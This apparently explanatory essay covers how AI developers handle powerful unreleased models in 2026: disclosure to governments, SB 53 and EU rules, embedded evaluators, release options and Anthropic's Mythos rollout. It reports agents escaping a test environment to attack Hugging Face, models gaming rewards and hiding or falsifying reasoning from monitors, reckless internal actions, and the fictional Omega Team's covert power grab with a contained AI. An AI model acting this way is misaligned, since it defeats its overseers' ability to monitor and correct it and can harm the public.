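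These messages are compatible if the danger is serious but still some time away. However, people who had to decide how quickly to replace their systems needed to know how long they had.

A day later NIST (2026), which sets civilian standards for cryptography, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to switch to them faster. Britain's agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, saw no immediate threat and kept its 2030 target for the most important systems. It referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

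Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries that a rushed change could break important systems and cost far more than a planned one. Soghoian argues that officials should brief academic cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST should speak for the government. The NSA's job includes reading other people's secrets, so it can gain from a weakness the public doesn't know about.

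#### The pause in research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to two anonymous sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The sources also said the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant finding. The NSA disputed such reports the next day and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

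One source estimated that the pause lost Anthropic nearly two months, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the American lead in this field. Requiring security clearances would cause another problem, because the companies employ many foreign experts. Some non-American cryptographers could even lose access to their own work.

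The companies' public statements on this were mixed. In their joint statement, they cited a leading cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A day later, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it. Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail because foreign companies can do the research anyway.

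Telling the government first was a reasonable choice. Officials knew which networks mattered most, and a replacement for the weak methods already existed, so a few months of secrecy could give defenders a real advantage. But the companies gave up some control over their research and what they could tell the public.

AGI would be harder to handle this way because there is no tested replacement to install. Officials who learned of it early might have few options except to restrict, copy or take it. A developer should therefore bring proposals with its warning, such as which systems to secure first, which staff should keep access and when to inform the public.

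### Legal duties on unreleased models

The law requires some disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI both apply even before a model is released. The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The table describes both as originally adopted.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
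|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they must do before release | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from it | Assess risks and protect the model during development, and give regulators a report by the time it goes on sale |
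| When they must report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for theft of the weights |
| Largest fine | $1 million for each violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 53 is the clearer of the two about models that only the company can use. The framework it requires must address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, although they can set another reasonable schedule. The public does not see the summaries.

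With three months between summaries, a developer could send one, build AGI a week later, and use it for eleven weeks before the next was due. The law also doesn't require a company to announce that it has AGI. The company does have to assess the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The rules on incidents also have a high threshold. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could reasonably decide that an escape like the one at Hugging Face didn't qualify. The maximum fine for getting this wrong equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at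 its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not protect someone in the position Korbak described after the dismissals at OpenAI.

The EU code, unlike SB 53, requires signatories to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. European regulators could therefore learn that a company expects a dangerous model within a year. But the AI Act mainly concerns models on the European market, and it generally doesn't count a model as on the market if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product. If a company keeps its AGI internal but uses it to build the next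 model it sells, lawyers could argue about whether this exception applies.

A careful developer should ask regulators before it relies on a gap like this one. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient. To close the gaps, Arnold calls for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments.

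### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors see sensitive evidence and tell everyone else what they conclude from it, which is a compromise between publishing it and asking people to trust the company. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of training.

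Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

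| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside the company | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Right to redact | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
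| Delays | METR published one major assessment a week after its work at the company ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

Anthropic offers METR broad access and works with SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms. OpenAI offers several groups access to particular subjects. Broad access makes it easier to notice a problem nobody thought to ask about. Having several assessors makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly reviewer, and if one loses access, the others can continue.

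A company can let assessors state their conclusion and still remove most of the evidence for it, as METR's October assessment showed. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. This doesn't let readers check the findings, but it does stop a company from making a heavily edited report look complete. Every agreement with an assessor should include the same right.

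Delays in reporting could be a bigger problem near AGI. A request to delay a report by two months may be modest in an ordinary year, but a developer with a two-month lead could finish building AGI in that time. One remedy is to let assessors take urgent findings and the unredacted evidence directly to a government agency or the company's board while they argue with the company about the public version.

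### What Anthropic asked of lawmakers

The rules a developer asks for also reveal something about its intentions. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

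This is better evidence of Anthropic's preferences than a public essay, because the company did not expect the public to read it. It is still a proposal for negotiation, and Anthropic may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. The company also had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, because it had lost two models for 19 days under unpublished rules.

Officials would find this test very hard to meet. Anthropic agreed in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but its own staff had found no compelling evidence of a high weapons risk after more than nine months of work. Officials would have to prove more in less time and with less access. A lower standard of proof for a short delay, with court approval required to extend it, would give officials time to investigate while protecting companies from arbitrary orders.

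The bill would also have overridden some state laws. If those included SB 53, developers could have stopped sending California's government summaries of the risk from their internal models, unless the federal law contained a similar duty. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

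## Whether to release the model, sell its work or keep it

Governments can block a release but rarely force one, so a developer still has to decide who outside its staff may use its model. It could restrict the model to staff and fund itself with what the AI produces, as a team of researchers does in the best-known story about a secret AGI.

### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opens the book *Life 3.0* (2017) with "The Tale of the Omega Team", which Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* reprints with small cuts. A few researchers inside a technology company have built an AI called Prometheus. It is worse than people at many things but very good at programming AI systems. The team hides it from governments and even from most of their colleagues, and then goes through five steps:

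1. **Self-improvement.** At nine on a Friday morning, the team sets Prometheus to redesign itself. It finishes a slightly better version by ten o'clock, and by nightfall it is good enough to earn money.
2. **First income.** Prometheus writes small programs that do paid online tasks, such as transcribing recordings, under thousands of invented names. Every dollar the team spends on rented computers brings back more than two, usually after about eight hours. The team stops at about $1 million a day, because earning more would attract attention.
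3. **A media company.** A week after the launch, the team opens a website that sells animated series made by Prometheus. The cover story is that independent film-makers in remote places produce them. The site takes $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three.
4. **Inventions.** Shell companies build data centres for Prometheus. Scientists in several countries receive its research reports and believe that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years the team has the best computer hardware in the world, which it keeps for itself, while companies it secretly owns sell new batteries, solar panels and medicines.
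5. **Political power.** The team runs free news channels at a loss until people trust them, and then uses them to change voters' minds. Politicians whom Prometheus has chosen win elections, and an alliance of the team's companies gradually takes over the work of governments.

Throughout the story, the team sells what Prometheus makes but never lets a customer use Prometheus. The team even gives up computer games, which look like the best business, because a game has to run on the player's own machine and Prometheus might hide a way to escape in the code, which it couldn't do in a film.

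Secrecy also costs the team money. The team avoids making films with realistic actors, since people would ask who the actors were. *AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023) quotes a passage from the book in which the team considers hacking companies for inside information and trading on it, but decides this isn't worth the attention it might draw.

#### What the story assumes

The first step assumes that an AI can redesign itself within an hour. Real developers need long training runs and experiments to find out whether a new design works. Even Anthropic's roughly doubled pace is far slower than ten versions a day.

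The later steps depend on this speed because it leaves the team without competitors. Today, anyone can rent an AI that transcribes recordings, draws pictures and writes software. A developer that kept its AI hidden would earn money only from work the AI did better or more cheaply than the AIs its competitors could rent.

The story also assumes that computing power is cheap. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $183 million a day, mostly from selling access to its models openly, and its computing bill was close to $109 million a day. Even after three months of rapid growth, the Omega Team's media business would barely cover that bill.

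The scenario's least realistic assumption is that the project stays secret after the first few weeks. Thousands of people work for its front companies, lawyers hide who owns them, and nobody who knows the truth talks. A real developer rents chips from companies that can see how many it uses, and its staff speak to reporters. It might keep a model secret for some months, but hiding a worldwide business for years would be much harder.

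The Omega Team is more careful than real companies about containing its AI. Prometheus has no internet connection, and the team wipes its transcription program's memory after every recording. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to New Left Review, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would eventually escape even with the team's precautions.

No company is known to have copied the team's disguises or its political plan. But a developer could openly do what the team does in the middle of the story, keeping its best model to itself and selling the model's work.

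### Five degrees of exposure

The table lists a developer's options from least to most exposed. The entries are judgements about a model at or near AGI.

| Option | Income | Safety | Risk of copying | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model internal | None directly, so older models have to pay the bills | No customer can misuse it, but staff can, and it can still escape or do damage | Lowest, unless someone steals the weights | Perhaps nothing |
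| Sell only its results | High if single results are valuable, such as a new drug, but slow to arrive | Staff can check each result before it leaves the company | Low, though rivals learn what is possible | That a strong model exists, but little about how it behaves |
| Give chosen partners access | Moderate, from a few customers paying high prices | The developer knows who its users are | Moderate, since a partner may leak or lose control of an account | What the developer and its partners choose to tell |
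| Release a weakened version | High | Depends on whether the safeguards hold | High, because rivals can train their own models on its answers | What most of the model can do |
| Release it fully | Highest at first | Anyone can misuse it, but anyone can also use it for defence | Highest | Nearly everything the model can do |

A developer that fully releases the model but keeps it on its own servers can still cut off a dangerous user or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, it can't take them back, and it loses most of the income because others can run the model themselves.

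A developer can use several options at once. In 2026 Anthropic kept some models internal, published their results, gave partners a restricted model and sold the public a version with safeguards.

### Results without the model

The clearest examples of the public seeing a model's work without having access to the model come from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of results from what it called an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's products.

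*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines what outsiders could learn from the release. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results. Of these, 63% solved the whole problem and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Outsiders can calculate that rate only because OpenAI also published the number of attempts. A developer that published only its successes could make a model look much more reliable than it is.

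Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, the whole project used between $400,000 and $4 million of computing power. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so a developer with an internal model can produce a lot of valuable work without taking many chips from other uses.

Outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company. For 42% of the results, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A reader still has to check that the Lean version of the problem matches the original. The other results need human checking. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

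The model itself is much harder to study this way. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The proofs don't show whether the model tried to cheat, ignored instructions or behaved differently when it thought nobody was watching. Withholding the full reasoning also makes the model harder to copy, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

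Anthropic's unreleased models produced an even more famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers predicts that certain points, called the zeros of the zeta function, all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that an "unreleased research version of Claude" had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

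According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean code before there was a formal paper. His work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he admitted he had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument. A developer could likewise have an engineering design or a medical treatment that it doesn't fully understand, and no computer can check those as completely as it can check a proof.

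The episode also shows how much control a developer has over when it announces a result. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday night and asked Amodei about announcing it because Anthropic was about to sell its shares to the public. The shares began trading on Thursday, and Alpöge announced the proof on Friday. The five-day delay did no harm, but a company can just as easily hold back news of a dangerous ability, and for longer.

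OpenAI and Anthropic gave these results away, so the results are weak evidence about whether a developer could support itself by selling such work. They do show that publishing results reveals to rivals and the public that a much stronger model exists, so a developer that wanted to hide its AGI could not announce a string of famous proofs.

### How Anthropic released Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models went through several of the options in a few months. The table shows who could use them at each stage.

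| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, to an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | More than 50 partner organisations, to Mythos Preview for defensive security work |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, a version with safeguards; existing partners, to Mythos 5, with fewer |
| September | The public, to Fable 5.1; vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, to Mythos 5.1 |

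#### Staff first

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of Mythos Preview, explains why Anthropic didn't sell the model to everyone. Without human help, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Attackers could use that ability as easily as defenders.

Before staff across the company began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, the first review of this kind it had arranged. It later called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. But it also reported that early versions had taken some reckless actions inside the company and that internal use had revealed problems in its safety processes, so the review had not found every problem.

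Anthropic chose to withhold the model, although its scaling policy did not require it to. Different leaders, or the same leaders with less money, could have decided to sell.

#### Partners next

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme the partners joined. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic charged them $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

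In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary to give the whole software industry time to prepare before other companies' models could do the same things.

Others suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which people recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous in 2019 and released in full nine months later. A company gets free publicity by calling its product too dangerous to sell. Anthropic was also short of chips, which gave it a commercial reason to limit access to an expensive model. But publicity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the flaws were real and the partners could confirm them in their own software.

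#### Then a weakened version for everyone

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first restricted the model to a handful of organisations, then began selling a public version less than three months later. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

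Anthropic explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask of Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. The same happens when the classifiers detect signs of distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers to train its own. The classifiers flag requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of those requests are harmless.

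Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The company considers its cybersecurity safeguards extremely hard to break, but not impossible. Outsiders in a paid competition spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Such a jailbreak is a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any request. AISI made progress towards one in a short first test.

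This was a good commercial compromise for Anthropic. It could sell most of the model's capabilities to millions of people at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, while the partners kept access to the rest. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) shows that the company used the same arrangement for its next models.

The arrangement has two weaknesses for a developer with AGI. First, the classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied the weights could run it without them. Second, the arrangement works best when dangerous requests are a small share of what people ask for. An AGI might be dangerous in many more areas, such as persuasion, finance or AI research, and the developer would have to choose between blocking them all, which would make the product much less useful, and blocking only a few, which would be much riskier.

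### Staff who think the newest models are unsafe to release

By November, some people at the leading companies doubted that even this kind of release could continue. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models far more powerful than any on sale and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

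The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting around safety rules. The most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that many existing safety methods would fail once models were smart enough to trick their developers.

People at the companies disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, others wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

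An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In October, the company had said it was working to responsibly release the model behind its mathematical results, so it had not given up on selling such models. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models.

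#### How far the anonymous sources can be trusted

Two dozen sources are a lot for one news report, and it would be hard for that many people to invent the same debate. Neither company denied in its published reply that the debate is taking place. Public evidence also supports parts of the account. The mathematical results show that the unreleased models are very capable, and AISI has reported separately that leading models are becoming harder to monitor.

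The sources can't show how common these fears are. "Many employees" could mean hundreds of people or a few dozen on safety teams, and worried employees have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones. Sources familiar with the debate may not have tested the models themselves. Some may also have wanted to influence the debate, and claiming that a model is too powerful to release can make the company that built it look good.

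The report is therefore good evidence that people inside both companies are seriously discussing whether to stop releasing their best models. It is weaker evidence that the models can't be made safe. Outsiders could judge that only from test results or from assessors with access to the models.

### When holding back helps

Keeping a model internal removes most of the danger of misuse, such as a criminal using it to plan an attack. It helps much less if the main danger is that the AI has goals of its own, because the AI can do harm from inside the company. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

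A developer that fears misalignment should restrict its own use of the model as well as its customers'. If it considers a model too dangerous to sell but lets thousands of agents based on it write code and run experiments, it is still taking much of the risk, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

One argument for wide release is that it would help more organisations defend themselves. Most organisations were not among Anthropic's partners. A hospital or a small software company benefits if a partner fixes software it uses, but it can't search its own systems with the restricted model. If criminals later get an equally good model from someone else, these organisations will be unprepared. Wide release would let them start at once, but it would also give criminals immediate access, and an attacker needs only one flaw that a defender hasn't fixed. It is better to give defenders a head start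 and then widen access, provided that the developer uses the delay to reach more than the largest companies.

Scrutiny is another reason to release. Millions of users will try things that no test team thought of, and independent researchers can publish what they find without asking permission. But a developer can get some of this scrutiny by giving outside assessors access, and it shouldn't use the public to find out whether an AI might cause a catastrophe.

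Release also spreads the benefits. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times as fast, and that in its own tests the model found strong candidates for nine of 14 targets. When Fable 5 came out, nearly all biologists outside Anthropic who asked about this kind of work got answers from the older model. The restriction may have prevented a disaster, but it probably also delayed some useful medicine, and both effects are hard to measure.

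Because people can recover from most hacking and fraud, these benefits justify accepting some misuse, but they don't justify fully releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic. One pandemic could outweigh all the benefits. Publishing such a model's weights would be especially reckless because the developer could never take them back.

### The gap between insiders and everyone else

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. If progress speeds up, the gap between the models available to staff and to the public can widen even if the delay stays the same. At twice the old pace, 15 weeks equals about 30 weeks of earlier development, and at eight times the old pace, it equals more than two years. In restricted fields such as hacking, the delay has no fixed end.

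A wide gap between the best models and the ones the public can use gives insiders advantages over everyone else in business and politics. It also misleads voters, journalists and most lawmakers, who judge AI by the models they can try. They may think that warnings about AI are exaggerated and that there is still plenty of time to write rules.

A developer can reduce this problem without releasing the model. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview, its first for a model that it wasn't selling generally. A developer could publish one for every internal model that is much better than its public ones, leaving out details that would help criminals or rivals. It could also say when it will next review the decision to hold a model back. The main drawback is that rivals learn how far ahead the developer is, but they will probably learn that anyway if it publishes famous proofs.

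Partner programmes still leave a gap, though a narrower one. The first organisations to get Mythos Preview included some of the richest companies in the world. Choosing them made sense because so many people depend on their software. With AGI, the same choice would give a few large companies a great advantage over their competitors, and the developer would decide which ones.

Mills reports that some people would like the strongest models to stay inside the leading companies, which would sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. This is close to the Omega Team's business, except that the companies wouldn't disguise what they were doing. Keeping the models inside would let staff check more of what leaves the company and make the models harder to copy. But the developer would also have a reason to enter its customers' markets. For example, instead of renting its AI to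 drug makers for a fee, it could develop the drugs itself and take the whole profit.

Outsiders could watch for signs of that change. A developer might stop offering its newest models to other businesses, buy a drug company or a software firm, and begin to release products faster than would be expected from its number of employees. It might have an ordinary commercial reason for any one of these steps, but together they would suggest it had decided that using its AI itself was worth more than selling access to it.
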